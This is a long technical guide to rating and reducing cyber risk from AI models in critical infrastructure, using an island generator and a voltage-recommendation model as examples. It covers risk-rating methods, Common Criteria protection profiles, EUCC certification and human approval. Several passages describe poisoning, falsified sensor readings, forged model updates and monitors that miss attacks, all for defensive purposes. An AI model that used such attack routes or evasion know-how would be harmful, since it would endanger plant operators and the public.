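Even a range this wide can be enough to make a decision. A measure that prevents the breakdown is worthwhile at €1,000 a year if the likelihood is above 0.05%, but at €40,000 a year only if it is above 2%. On these figures, the operator should buy the cheaper measure and refuse the other.

The main fault is that a smooth curve from 10,000 draws looks like data even though its inputs were guesses. The program also assumes by default that the steps vary independently, but better AI tools could raise both the number of attempts and their success rate. If these two values always rose and fell together, the 90% range would widen to between 0.004% and 2.5%.

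Simulation can also show how an attack might spread through a plant. Camacho and colleagues divide an organisation into blocks on several levels, much like the Purdue model. Some blocks can be AI components or defences that use AI. The assessor estimates where an attack would enter and how likely each block is to fail, both when attacked from outside and when attacked from a connected block. The simulation then runs the attack many times and counts how often each block fails.

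With only two routes, the calculation is easy to do by hand. Suppose 80% of attacks on the generator's owner enter through the office network and must get past three defences, with success probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50%. The other 20% enter through the supplier and must get past two, with success probabilities of 20% and 50%. An attack reaches the model with probability 0.80 × 0.06 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.068, or 6.8%. A real network has loops and many more routes, so the calculation needs the program. Either way, the result is the probability that an attack reaches the model once it has started.

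### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. It shows which steps depend on each other and lets an assessor revise a likelihood given new evidence, which is useful for learned models because an attack can look like drift.

Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has poisoned the maintenance model. Its accuracy then drops, which would happen with 80% of poisoned models and 10% of healthy ones, so the chance of poisoning rises to about 7.5%. The next day, staff find an unexplained login to the server that holds the training data. They would expect such a login in 50% of poisoning cases and 2% of others, so the chance of poisoning rises to about 67%, and retraining on the same data would be a bad idea.

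The calculation assumes that the two signs have no common cause apart from poisoning. If engineers were working on the sensors that week, their work could explain both the login and the drop in accuracy, and the diagram needs another arrow. Each arrow increases the number of probabilities to estimate, and an effect with five possible yes-or-no causes needs 32. Because hardly any attacks have been recorded, experts have to supply nearly all of these probabilities, so small networks are usually better than large ones.

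### Adversarial risk analysis

The methods so far take the probability that an attacker will choose a particular target as given. *Adversarial risk analysis* estimates it by considering the decision from the attacker's side. The assessor lists the attacker's options and estimates the cost, chance of success and gain for each.

Suppose an extortion group expects €1 million if it stops the generator. Attacking the controllers costs it €100,000 and works 30% of the time, for an expected profit of €200,000. Attacking the model costs €50,000 and works 10% of the time, for an expected profit of €50,000. The group chooses the controllers. If better passwords cut the success rate of attacking the controllers to 12%, the expected profit falls to €20,000 and the group chooses the model instead, even though the model hasn't changed.

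The assessor doesn't know the attacking group's real figures, so they enter ranges, and the program works out the best option for each of 1,000 simulated attackers. If 120 of them would choose to attack the AI model and the chance of any attack is 4% a year, the chance of an attempt on the model is 0.12 × 4% = 0.48% a year. This gives a reasoned estimate of the share of attackers who would target a model when there is no data on that share.

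The method also replaces one unknown with several others. Nobody can put a monetary value on what a group gains from publicity or revenge, and some attackers, like the intruder in Monterrey, change targets partway through. The method is most convincing for predicting how a new defence will shift attacks from one target to another, because errors in estimating the attacker's overall wealth or ambition affect both targets.

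### Starting from the consequences

An operator can also give likelihood a much smaller part. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* for infrastructure. It assumes that a skilled and well-funded attacker will eventually get in, and has four phases:

1. The operator identifies the few events that would do unacceptable damage, and ranks them by criteria such as the area affected, the duration and the difficulty of recovery.
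2. Engineers map the equipment, software, suppliers and people involved in each event.
3. The team works out how an attacker would cause the event, including what information and access they would need.
4. Engineers change the plant or its procedures so that the attack can't cause the event, or so that the damage stays tolerable.

For the island, the worst event is a broken generator in January. The team would find that an attacker could cause this through the maintenance model and the vibration cut-out. The team might then install a mechanical cut-out with no network connection, which works regardless of how the attacker got in or whether anyone ever fools the model.

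MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) recommends that national governments start with the sectors that depend on AI, then identify the AI-enabled functions whose disruption could be debilitating. Security requirements would apply to the hardware and software behind those functions. MITRE recommends first deciding what level of consequences is unacceptable, then whether to use AI for a function at all, and then how much to protect it. It also singles out AI whose disruption could spread harm on a large scale.

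If likelihood counts for so little, every severe risk will be rated urgent. Failures at a dam, a chlorine store and a control room can each cause deaths, but an operator with one engineer can't redesign all three this year. The ranking could also draw money away from preventing moderate losses that happen every few months.

The reply is that a strict threshold leaves a short list. MITRE cites a 2013 US executive order under which officials and operators looked for organisations where a cyber incident could be catastrophic, which "dramatically narrowed" the number under consideration. The operator can then start with the events on the list that are least expensive to prevent or easiest to cause. Ease of attack is part of likelihood, but here it only helps to order events that all deserve attention, so a rough attack potential score is good enough. This reply is convincing when a €3,000 switch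 can protect a generator. It is much weaker when the only remedy is a second power station, because the operator then has to know whether the chance of an attack is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

### Which method for which decision

Most assessments need two or three of these methods, and the decision should determine which.

| Decision | Suitable method | Main thing to watch |
|---|---|---|
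| Can a product resist a given type of attacker? | Attack potential | The score goes out of date and leaves out motive |
| Which of fifty threats need a closer look? | Risk matrix with numerical grades | Wrong rankings near the cut-offs |
| Is an assistant safe to connect, and after how many attempts should it lock a user out? | Red-team success rate | Attempts are rarely independent |
| What figure should stand in for a step without data? | Structured expert judgement | Ranges that are too narrow |
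| Is a measure worth its price? | Simulation over ranges | Guesses that look like data, and steps that vary together |
| Does a drop in accuracy point to an attack? | Small Bayesian network | Signs with a common cause |
| Where will attackers go after a new defence? | Adversarial risk analysis | Attackers whose aims nobody knows |
| May a model act on the plant, and which failures must the design rule out? | Consequence-first method | A list of severe events that grows too long |

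## Writing security requirements as a protection profile

Once an operator has rated its threats, it has to get its suppliers to protect against them. It can require their products to meet a *protection profile*, a reusable statement of the security requirements for a type of product, such as payment terminals. The format comes from the Common Criteria (the international standard ISO/IEC 15408), and a laboratory can test individual products against the profile. If the operator instead wrote its own security clauses into every contract, each supplier would interpret them differently and nobody independent would check the result.

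There seems to be no certified protection profile for learned models in general yet. The format is still useful to an operator that never certifies anything, because the author has to trace every requirement to a reason. Ten of the 17 US sector assessments did not trace any of their protective measures this way.

### What a profile contains

A protection profile first defines the *target of evaluation*, which is the product, or the part of it, that the laboratory will examine. If the target includes only the server software, a laboratory could approve the product without examining the model. The rest of the profile describes the security problem and then the solution.

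| Part | What it states | Example for a model that advises a control room |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Who could do what to which asset | An intruder falsifies readings so that the model gives unsafe advice |
| Organisational security policies | Rules that the product must help the operator to follow | The operator keeps a record of all advice for six months |
| Assumptions | Conditions outside the product that the author takes for granted | Only authorised staff can enter the server room |
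| Security objectives | The intended solution in plain words, for the product or its surroundings | The product installs only updates that the supplier has signed |
| Functional requirements | What the product must do, in standard wording | The product checks each signature and rejects the update if the check fails |
| Assurance requirements | What evidence the supplier must provide and what the laboratory must examine | The laboratory tries to install a forged update |

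Every threat and policy needs at least one objective, and every objective must address a threat, policy or assumption. The author also has to explain why the objectives are enough.

The laboratory does not test a profile's assumptions, so the operator has to make sure they hold. Buyers should therefore read them first. For example, a profile could assume that trained staff check every recommendation the AI system makes. A product that regularly gave dangerous advice could then pass, and the operator would have to deal with tired employees who accept every recommendation.

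The Common Criteria supply a catalogue of ready-made requirements, called components. Each has a code, such as FAU_GEN.1, where FAU is the class (security audit), GEN the family (generating audit data) and 1 the component. Many components have blanks for the author to fill in, such as the events that the product must log. If nothing in the catalogue fits, the author can define an *extended component*, which must be objective enough for a laboratory to decide whether a product meets it.

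A profile can also be modular, with a base that contains the requirements every product must meet and modules that add requirements for particular features. For AI, the base might cover signed updates for all models, and a module might cover prompt injection for models that process text.

### From the profile to a certificate

A laboratory checks that the profile is complete and consistent before any product is evaluated against it. In the EU, only a public body or a certification body with approval for that particular profile may then certify it. According to a recital of the EU rules, reproduced by Lexaris, this is because profiles are the benchmark for many products.

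A supplier that wants a certificate for its product goes through these steps:

1. The supplier writes a *security target*, which has the same structure as a profile but describes one specific product, and claims that it conforms to the profile.
2. The laboratory checks this claim. If the profile demands *strict* conformance, the security target must include all its requirements and may add more. *Exact* conformance allows no additions beyond those the profile permits, and *demonstrable* conformance allows a different solution that is at least as good.
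3. The laboratory examines the design, the instructions and the way the supplier develops the product, and tests the security functions.
4. It searches for weaknesses and tries to exploit them.
5. A certification body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

A supplier can also write a security target without a protection profile. The buyer then has to judge whether the supplier chose sensible requirements, and can't easily compare the product with a competitor's.

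One assurance requirement, the *vulnerability analysis level* (AVA_VAN), sets how thoroughly the laboratory must search for vulnerabilities and how capable an attacker the product must withstand. Attacker capability is graded as in the attack potential table in the previous section. The last column gives the matching label in the EU scheme described below.

| AVA_VAN level | The product must withstand an attacker with | EU label |
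|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic potential | Substantial |
| 3 | Enhanced-basic potential | High |
| 4 | Moderate potential | High |
| 5 | High potential | High |

A product passes level 3 if every successful attack the laboratory finds scores at least 14 points. In the earlier example, replacing the weights of the generator's maintenance model scored exactly 14 for an attacker without AI help, so a product with this weakness could barely pass. With AI help the attack scored 8, so the same product would fail at every level if the laboratory found the weakness. Two laboratories could therefore reach opposite verdicts if they assume different amounts of AI help.

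### The 2026 edition and the EU scheme

ISO published the current edition of ISO/IEC 15408 in May 2026. The part that sets out the general model changed modestly, with clearer terminology, better rules for combining modules, and corrections. In March, the standard's user forum had complained to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the committee responsible for the standard, that applying the 2022 edition meant consulting 263 pages of errata and interpretations.

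The EU's certification scheme, EUCC, still uses the 2022 edition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2025) sets the scheme's rules and also allows certificates under the older version 3.1 until the end of 2027. A profile author who wants EU certificates soon should probably choose the 2022 edition.

EUCC does not let suppliers assess their own products, but the AI Act lets providers of infrastructure systems do so. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, once the EU has formally cited a cybersecurity certification scheme, the authorities presume that a system certified under it meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. A profile that covered all of Article 15(5) could therefore save a provider some work.

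The label "high" is misleading because a level 3 product can carry it but only has to withstand an attacker two grades below "high" potential. The label must also show the AVA_VAN level, so a buyer can check it. Levels 4 and 5 are mostly for smartcards and hardware in secure casings. Other products can reach them only if they fall under a profile that the EU has listed for this purpose, or in exceptional cases with a national authority's approval. Since no AI profile is on the list, level 3 is the practical limit for a learned model.

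A certificate can also exclude a product's AI functions. In March 2025 the security company Clavister announced that its "AI-powered" firewall software had a Common Criteria certificate. Three months later, Clavister (2025) clarified that the AI functions were outside the security target. According to the standard (ISO, 2026), an evaluation is meaningful only for the properties that the laboratory evaluated and the methods it used. Buyers can now check what a certificate covers more easily, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) requires the EU agency ENISA to publish the security target behind every EUCC certificate.

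### A short profile for a model that recommends voltages

In this invented example, an electricity distributor uses a model that reads 40 measurements from its network and recommends a voltage for each substation every 15 minutes. Control-room staff accept or refuse each recommendation. Voltage that is too high damages customers' equipment, while voltage that is too low overheats motors and may cause protective devices to disconnect parts of the network.

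The target of evaluation consists of the weights, the program that runs them, the settings file and the screen that shows the recommendations. It excludes the sensors, the network and the supplier's training computers. The profile's assumptions are that only authorised staff can enter the server room and that the control room has a voltage display independent of the model. A policy requires the operator to keep records for six months.

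| Threat | Objectives | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal group that has broken into the supplier's download server replaces an update with a model that recommends excessive voltages | The product installs only updates that the supplier has signed, and records every attempt | FCS_COP.1 (cryptographic operation), FDP_ITC.1 (import of data), FAU_GEN.1 (audit data generation) |
| A contractor with access to the control-room server overwrites the stored weights or settings | The product detects the change, stops giving recommendations and alerts staff | FDP_SDI.2 (monitoring of stored data), FPT_FLS.1 (safe failure), FAU_GEN.1 |
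| An intruder in the measurement network falsifies a few readings so that the model recommends an unsafe voltage | A few false readings change the recommendation only slightly. Outside the product, a conventional device blocks any setting beyond fixed limits | An extended component for the product. The operator has to install the device |

The catalogue covers the *origin of updates* well. FCS_COP.1 specifies the cryptography for checking a signature, and the author can fill in a blank in FDP_ITC.1 to bar unsigned weights from the product. The FCO_NRO family covers proof of origin from the sender's side, which is useful if the profile also covers the supplier's signing tool. Checking a signature does not detect poisoning that occurred before the supplier signed the model. Assurance requirements on the supplier's development process can help, but the author should state that this process includes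 collecting and storing training data, because the standard wording is written for ordinary software.

For the *integrity of stored data*, the author fills in the blanks of FDP_SDI.2 to require the product to check for any change to the weights or settings since the last approved installation and to stop making recommendations if it finds one. This does not prevent someone with a valid password from changing a setting through the product's own menu, so a full profile would also limit who may use that menu.

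*Safe failure* under FPT_FLS.1 means that the product stays in a secure state when certain failures occur. The author lists the failures (missing readings, a failed integrity check, a crash) and describes the secure state, in which the product issues no new recommendation and the last approved voltages remain in force. The component only helps with failures that the product can recognise. It does not help when an intruder has fooled the model, because the model still runs normally and its bad recommendations look the same as good ones.

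*Audit* is also straightforward. FAU_GEN.1 lets the author specify which events the product records. These should include the readings behind each recommendation, since investigators can't otherwise tell a manipulated input from an ordinary error. FAU_SAA.2, "profile based anomaly detection", covers people who use the system in unusual ways, though its name may lead an inexperienced author to mistake it for a defence against false readings.

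The catalogue has nothing suitable for *resistance to manipulated inputs*. The author has to define an extended component, perhaps with this wording:

> When an attacker alters at most [number] readings by at most [size], the recommended voltage shall stay within [margin] of the recommendation for the true readings.

The distributor might enter 3 readings, 2% and a margin of 1%. The number of readings should come from the threat. For example, if one field device handles three sensors, an intruder who takes over that device controls three readings.

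A laboratory could test the requirement on 1,000 recorded situations. There are 9,880 ways to choose 3 of 40 readings, so the test has 9.88 million combinations even before the laboratory decides how much to change each reading. The laboratory would have to use the model's weights to search for the worst cases. One violation would fail the product, but finding none does not prove that none exists, so a fair requirement would also specify the search method and computing time.

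Other profiles would need extended components for prompt injection, training data extraction and poisoning through user feedback. ENISA's *AI and Cybersecurity*, a set of slides from 2024, listed such components and new protection profiles among the prerequisites for certifying AI. ISO is in the early stages of developing a standard, ISO/IEC 26160, that will include a new class of functional requirements for AI and notes on how laboratories should apply the existing assurance requirements to it. Until the standard appears, profile writers will probably define resistance to manipulated inputs in different ways, and buyers won't be able to compare the certificates.

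### The AI protection profile of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, Ilyes Azouani of the French testing company CLR Labs presented a protection profile for AI at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the profile as modular and intended for machine learning systems in general. The profile takes its AI-specific assets from the draft European standard prEN 18282.

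CLR Labs does not appear to have published the profile, and nobody appears to have certified it. An operator that wants to use it should ask the company for the text and check the list of profiles on the Common Criteria website, since the profile's status could change quickly.

There seem to be few alternatives. None of the profiles recommended in the EU's December 2025 rules is for AI. They mainly cover smartcards, payment terminals, cryptographic hardware and tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. In March 2026 the users' forum named nine technical communities that develop profiles, and AI was only a possible subject for a new community. The biometrics community is probably the closest, because face recognition usually relies on learned models, but its work will not help much with voltage recommendations.

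France is developing evaluation methods rather than a profile. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, set up a working group with French laboratories in 2025, according to ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026). The group has produced general approaches that use the Common Criteria with some extensions and are not limited to a particular use or level. It will seek international approval for them. If they are approved, a laboratory could evaluate an AI product against a security target even where no profile exists.

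### Whether evaluators must attack the model itself

Azouani and his co-presenters argue that ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing are a solid basis for certifying AI if laboratories concentrate on the AI-specific assets. They say current practice concentrates on exploiting the model. Under their approach, testers of the voltage model would try to forge an update, overwrite the weights and break into the measurement network, rather than search for readings that fool the model.

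This approach is practical because laboratories already have the skills it requires, and the same tests work for almost any kind of model. It also fits what is known about real attackers, who usually prefer stealing a password to crafting a malicious input.

The amount of research on attacking models is another argument for a protection profile. A laboratory has to search public sources for known weaknesses. According to the proposal for ISO/IEC 25959, the planned attack potential standard for deep learning, which BSI hosts for public comment, 613 papers from 2022 to 2024 had "poisoning attacks" in the title, in addition to roughly 2,750 on adversarial attacks. Only 57 had "buffer overflow", a classic flaw in ordinary software. At 15 minutes per paper, one person would need about 17 working weeks for the papers on adversarial attacks alone, while a whole low-level evaluation should take only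 a few months.

The proposal leads to a different conclusion: laboratories should still attack the model, but choose the attacks according to how much is at stake.

| Risk to users | Example | Attacks the laboratory should concentrate on |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Image recognition for personal use | Simple attacks by someone who knows little or nothing about the model |
| Significant | An automatic shop till that recognises goods | Physical attacks that have worked in the real world, such as a sticker that makes an expensive item look cheap |
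| High | Object detection in a self-driving car | Attacks with full knowledge of the model, its training data and its defences |

Some specialists at testing companies also stress that AI cybersecurity differs from traditional cybersecurity, as Wallace Ruiz (2026) did at the start of a talk in *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*.

The disagreement comes down to whether an attacker can influence the model without first breaking into a system. If every reading reaches the voltage model through authenticated devices on a closed network, conventional testing shows how hard a reading is to falsify, which is most of what the operator needs to know. If the model also uses a public weather forecast, or a language model reads manuals from several suppliers, an attacker may not need to break in. In the grid experiment described earlier, carefully chosen false states fooled the detector although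 nobody had touched its code or weights, so a penetration test of its server would have found nothing wrong.

The reference to prEN 18282 also weakens the case for conventional testing alone. The draft standard defines the AI assets that the profile uses, but its testing stage includes poisoning and hostile inputs, so a laboratory that left those out would cover only part of the standard.

Conventional tests are therefore enough for the forged update and the overwritten weights, but not for the falsified readings. A modular profile could accommodate both views. Its base would require conventional tests for every product, and an additional module would require testing the model with attacks if the product takes in outside data or its errors can endanger people. Most AI components in a control room would need the module.

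### Certifying a model that keeps changing

The main objection to certifying learned models is that a certificate covers one fixed version. Under EUCC, a supplier must promise that the products it sells as certified are "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated. A certificate normally lasts up to five years. A supplier that retrains its model every quarter would produce 20 versions in five years, and the laboratory would have tested only one.

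Ordinary software changes too, so EUCC has rules for updates. The December 2025 amendment distinguishes a *minor change*, which does not reduce the assurance the certificate gives, from a *major change*, which may. Minor changes need only a maintenance procedure, while major ones need a new evaluation. Several minor changes can together amount to a major one. ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025), published on 10 December, gives practical examples of which work a laboratory has to repeat.

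Whether retraining is a minor change probably depends on what the certificate covers. In the voltage example, the signature check, the integrity check and the audit log work the same way whatever the weights are, so new weights hardly affect the evidence for them. But the evidence for resistance to false readings comes from one particular set of weights, so every retraining looks like a major change for that requirement.

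Suppliers can respond in several ways, each with a cost:

- *Freeze the model.* The certificate remains accurate, but the model's accuracy decays as the network changes. A yearly retraining with a new evaluation may be a tolerable compromise where conditions change slowly.
- *Treat the weights as data.* The laboratory certifies the software that checks, stores and runs the weights. The supplier can then replace them freely, but the certificate gives no assurance about the model's recommendations.
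- *Certify the update process.* The laboratory approves a procedure for changes in advance, and the supplier follows it for each new version.

EUCC already allows the last of these for patches. Annex IV, as reproduced by Lexaris, covers patches that a supplier applies under an assessed patch management process, if the certification includes that process. For ordinary products, the idea is past the planning stage, since the 2026 ICCC conference programme includes a talk by Germany's cybersecurity agency and the laboratory secuvera on their practical experience with the patch management method ISO 9569.

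For the voltage model, the approved process might specify where the training data come from, who may change them, which attacks each new version must withstand and who signs the release. This is the most promising answer to the objection, but retraining can alter every weight in the model, whereas a patch typically repairs a known flaw and leaves most of the program alone. The supplier therefore has to repeat all the tests of the model's behaviour, not just those related to the change. It should also withhold some of the test data from the people who train the model, or an insider could poison the model in a way that the tests do not detect.

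A supplier that trains a separate model for each customer would need a certificate for every set of weights. EUCC now lets certification bodies certify a *product series*, meaning products with a common functional basis whose software may vary. The bodies decide case by case, and it is unclear whether they would accept models trained on different data as one series.

A certificate can also go out of date even if the product doesn't change. The amendment allows a reassessment when the threats change. If the product fails, the certification body must withdraw the certificate, but it may issue a new one with a different scope. Products could often lose their certificates this way as AI makes attacks easier. For example, a product that passed level 3 because its worst weakness scored 14 would lose its certificate if a reassessment scored the same weakness at 8.

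The Common Criteria are least suited to models hosted in a supplier's cloud. They were developed around products that customers install on their own premises, whereas the supplier of a cloud model can change it without the customer noticing. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 is studying whether "target of evaluation" needs a new definition for cloud services and AI. In March 2026 it extended the study by six months.

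Some officials doubt that adjustments like these will be enough. ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Mirko Malacario of Italy's cybersecurity agency, asks whether it still makes sense to certify products the current way. It probably doesn't for a model that learns continuously from live data, because no version exists long enough to evaluate. A model that the supplier retrains in planned steps is much easier to certify, which is a good reason to prefer planned retraining in a control room.

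### Other documents called profiles

NIST uses the word "profile" for a different kind of document. Its *community profiles* help organisations with similar needs set priorities within one of its voluntary frameworks. They do not describe a product, and no laboratory tests anything against them.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The preliminary draft, published in December 2025 as IR 8596, has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. An operator can use the first area to organise its own security programme, but it can't ask a supplier for a product that "conforms to IR 8596" and expect a test report. NIST is also developing *control overlays* for AI, which select and adapt security measures from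 its main catalogue and so are closer to a list of requirements.

Sheh and Stanley outlined the other NIST profile, for AI in critical infrastructure, in their concept note of April 2026. The profile will apply the AI Risk Management Framework, which covers trustworthiness in general as well as security. Its purpose overlaps with that of a protection profile, since it should help operators tell developers what they need. The planned subjects include predictable behaviour, safe failure and resistance to attack at every stage of a model's life. NIST does not seem to have released a draft. The project's web page, *Concept Note*, offered only the note and a sign-up form for interested organisations when NIST last updated it on 7 April.

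Industrial operators may already have requirements under IEC 62443, the main series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It has four *security levels*:

| Security level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, skills specific to industrial systems and moderate motivation |
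| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, skills specific to industrial systems and high motivation |

The operator divides the plant into zones and sets a target security level for each. Suppliers state which level their products can support, and the operator then checks what level the installed system achieves. These levels resemble the grades of attack potential, but they also reflect the attacker's motivation and apply to whole zones as well as single products. The numbers on the two scales do not correspond, so a product with AVA_VAN level 3 does not automatically suit a zone with security level 3.

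The requirements behind the security levels cover areas such as passwords, data integrity and network separation. They protect an AI component as they would any other software, but they include no test of whether false readings can fool a model. If the distributor puts its voltage model in a control-room zone at level 3 but feeds it readings from substations at level 1, an intruder can influence the advice staff receive by defeating only the weaker protection at a substation.

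## Choosing measures, accepting what remains and reassessing

A protection profile sets out what a supplier's product must do. The operator still has to choose its own measures, decide which remaining risks it can accept, and notice when the assessment no longer describes the plant.

### Giving every measure a risk to reduce

A measure can lower the chance that someone attempts an attack, lower the chance that it succeeds, limit the harm or shorten the recovery. The assessors should write down which of these effects each measure has, and on which threat, because that makes them explain how the measure is supposed to work. The table shows this for the island generator, using the threats from the section on catalogues.

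| Named risk | Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| A technician records bearing failures as routine work | An engineer compares a sample of the records with the removed parts, and all staff know it | Chance of an attempt |
| The calibration contractor shifts the vibration readings downwards | A second sensor that someone else calibrates | Chance of success |
| An intruder alters readings to hide a worn bearing | A mechanical vibration cut-out with no network connection | Harm |
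| A criminal group floods the supplier's service with requests | Staff keep making weekly rounds with a hand-held vibration meter | Harm |
| A criminal group replaces the weights through the supplier's update channel | The operator keeps the previous version ready to reinstall | Recovery time |

Money for a measure that addresses none of the listed risks would probably be better spent elsewhere. If no measure addresses a risk, somebody has to accept it openly. One measure can also address several risks. For example, the cut-out works against the contractor, the technician and the intruder, because all three need a bearing to fail unnoticed.

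### Measures that hold up when the likelihood is unknown

The simulation in the section on rating methods put the likelihood of a breakdown through the generator's model at roughly 0.01% to 1% a year, which was enough to decide some purchases. That range also favours some kinds of measure over others. For example, the cut-out might cost €300 a year over its life and reduce the loss from a breakdown from €2 million to €200,000. Training the model to resist false readings might cost €20,000 a year and halve the chance that they cause an error.

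The cut-out pays for itself if the likelihood is above 300 / 1,800,000, or about 0.017% a year, which is near the bottom of the range. The training pays for itself only if the likelihood is above 20,000 / (0.5 × 2,000,000), or 2% a year, which is above the top of the range. Once the cut-out is in place, a breakdown costs only €200,000, so the training would pay for itself only above 20% a year.

Bearings also fail from ordinary wear. If the model misses such a failure in 0.5% of years, the cut-out saves €9,000 a year even if nobody ever attacks. The operator can check the 0.5% against maintenance records, but it cannot check the likelihood of an attack that way.

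Measures that limit harm or shorten recovery tend to be the most reliable, because they work whatever the attacker did and even when there was no attacker. Removing a route into the plant is nearly as good, because it also stops undiscovered techniques that rely on that route. A filter for known attacks depends much more on predicting the attack correctly. Deterrence depends on the attacker's motives, which the assessor usually knows least about.

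Data theft is an exception, because stolen data cannot be made secret again. The operator has to prevent the theft or store less data. Ordinary precautions such as good passwords are another exception. They mainly reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, but they do so for dozens of threats at once, so they are worth having even without an estimate for each threat.

US policy has moved in a similar direction. Geller (2026), in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*, describes a shift in government strategy from prevention towards resilience, meaning the ability to keep working through an attack and recover from it. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, calls for operational resilience to become a central aim of US policy on AI security. Its 18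 recommendations to Congress and the administration still cover prevention, including stronger basic cybersecurity.

### What the joint guidance recommends

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, but it is the most detailed advice on measures for AI in OT. It advises operators to consider, before buying an AI system, whether an established technology would do the job. A conventional vibration alarm, for example, has no training data for an attacker to poison.

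*Data flow.* CISA recommends sending data, or only summaries of them, out of the OT network without allowing lasting access back in (see the section on scope). It also recommends one-way transfer into business networks and a staging area that the operator audits. An intruder in the supplier's cloud then has no standing connection to follow back to the controllers. But the intruder can still send a false prediction back by an approved route, such as the generator's scheduling software, and someone inside the plant can still alter readings before they leave. The design is also less suitable for models that control equipment than for models that only advise, because a model that controls equipment has to send commands into the OT network.

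Operators should limit how far AI controls equipment without a human in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delays. If a model updates control logic, CISA recommends building in points at which a person must step in. Safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or a change in the plant's state can trigger these interventions.

Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. The operator should set the thresholds for reverting in advance and add the steps for bypassing or replacing the model to its safety procedures and incident response plan. CISA's example of a trigger is output that falls below performance and safety thresholds. That trigger would miss an attacker who hides a fault by keeping the output normal, so the operator needs another, such as a hand-held meter reading that disagrees with the model.

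The contract with a supplier should cover where data are stored, how they are transmitted and who does what after an incident in the cloud, in addition to the disclosures and the right to disable AI features described in the section on scope. The right to disable a feature is of little use if the plant can no longer run without that feature, so the operator should try switching it off before signing.

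CISA's firmest judgement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. It considers them unreliable because they can invent plausible but false answers. Models have improved considerably in the year since, which weakens that reason, but the evidence on attacks supports the same conclusion. Even the most resistant model that Watson and colleagues tested often accepted a planted false fact, whereas a mechanical cut-out can't be misled this way because it doesn't read text. The guidance doesn't rule out using a language model to advise the person who makes the safety decision, but this is only safer if that person checks the advice.

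CISA describes a maintenance model with read-only access to plant data, a dashboard, full logs, regular red-team tests and a statistical check for outliers in the predicted downtime. The check would detect a burst of false warnings, but it would probably miss the attack on the generator, because the predictions stay normal while the bearing wears out.

### Whether human approval works

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. It leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of *commission*) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (errors of *omission*). An approval step can prevent only errors of commission, because if an attacker stops the generator's model from making recommendations, there is nothing for anyone to refuse.

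Experts asked to approve an AI's advice do not always catch it when it is wrong. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice made them abandon an estimate that had been right. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and the experts more reliant on the AI.

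The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Control-room operators are likely to do the same if their screen lets them accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written reason to refuse it.

Other evidence is more favourable to human approval. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that suited their work, and the three studies that found bias under such conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others paid people online to judge things they had no stake in. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets switched to wrong advice in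 3.9% of the relevant cases, against 9.0% for the general public. Training may explain the difference, although cadets differ from the public in other ways too. Withholding recommendations also means losing their benefits. In an online experiment with 35 medical providers, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found that AI information with recommendations improved decisions about life-saving treatment.

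Control-room staff who know their plant will probably overrule a bad recommendation more often than the most pessimistic studies suggest. But these experiments tested ordinary AI mistakes. An attacker can choose the most believable wrong recommendation and send it during a storm, so an assessor should treat 4% or 7% as an optimistic estimate of the share of attacks that get past a person.

The number of approvals may matter more than who gives them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people start rubber-stamping when they have to approve every decision at high volume. Suppose the voltage model from the previous section serves 30 substations and makes a recommendation for each every 15 minutes. That is 2,880 recommendations a day, and checking them at 20 seconds each would take 16 hours. If only changes that exceed 2% or come close to a limit need approval, staff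 might have 40 a day and could check each one properly. A fixed device has to keep the other changes within safe bounds.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match the form of oversight to the task in a similar way:

| Task | Role of people |
|---|---|
| Balancing load within milliseconds | None during the event, because people are too slow. Safety depends on limits built in beforehand |
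| Predictive maintenance and steady operation | They supervise and can override the system |
| Restoring service or reconfiguring a network | They must approve each high-consequence action |
| Managing a crisis | They set the goals and limits within which the AI works |

Having staff take over from the model, as in the last row, is less reliable than it may seem. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that stress and too much information also degrade human judgement in a crisis, which is when the model is most likely to meet conditions it was never trained for. Staff therefore need to practise taking over before a crisis happens.

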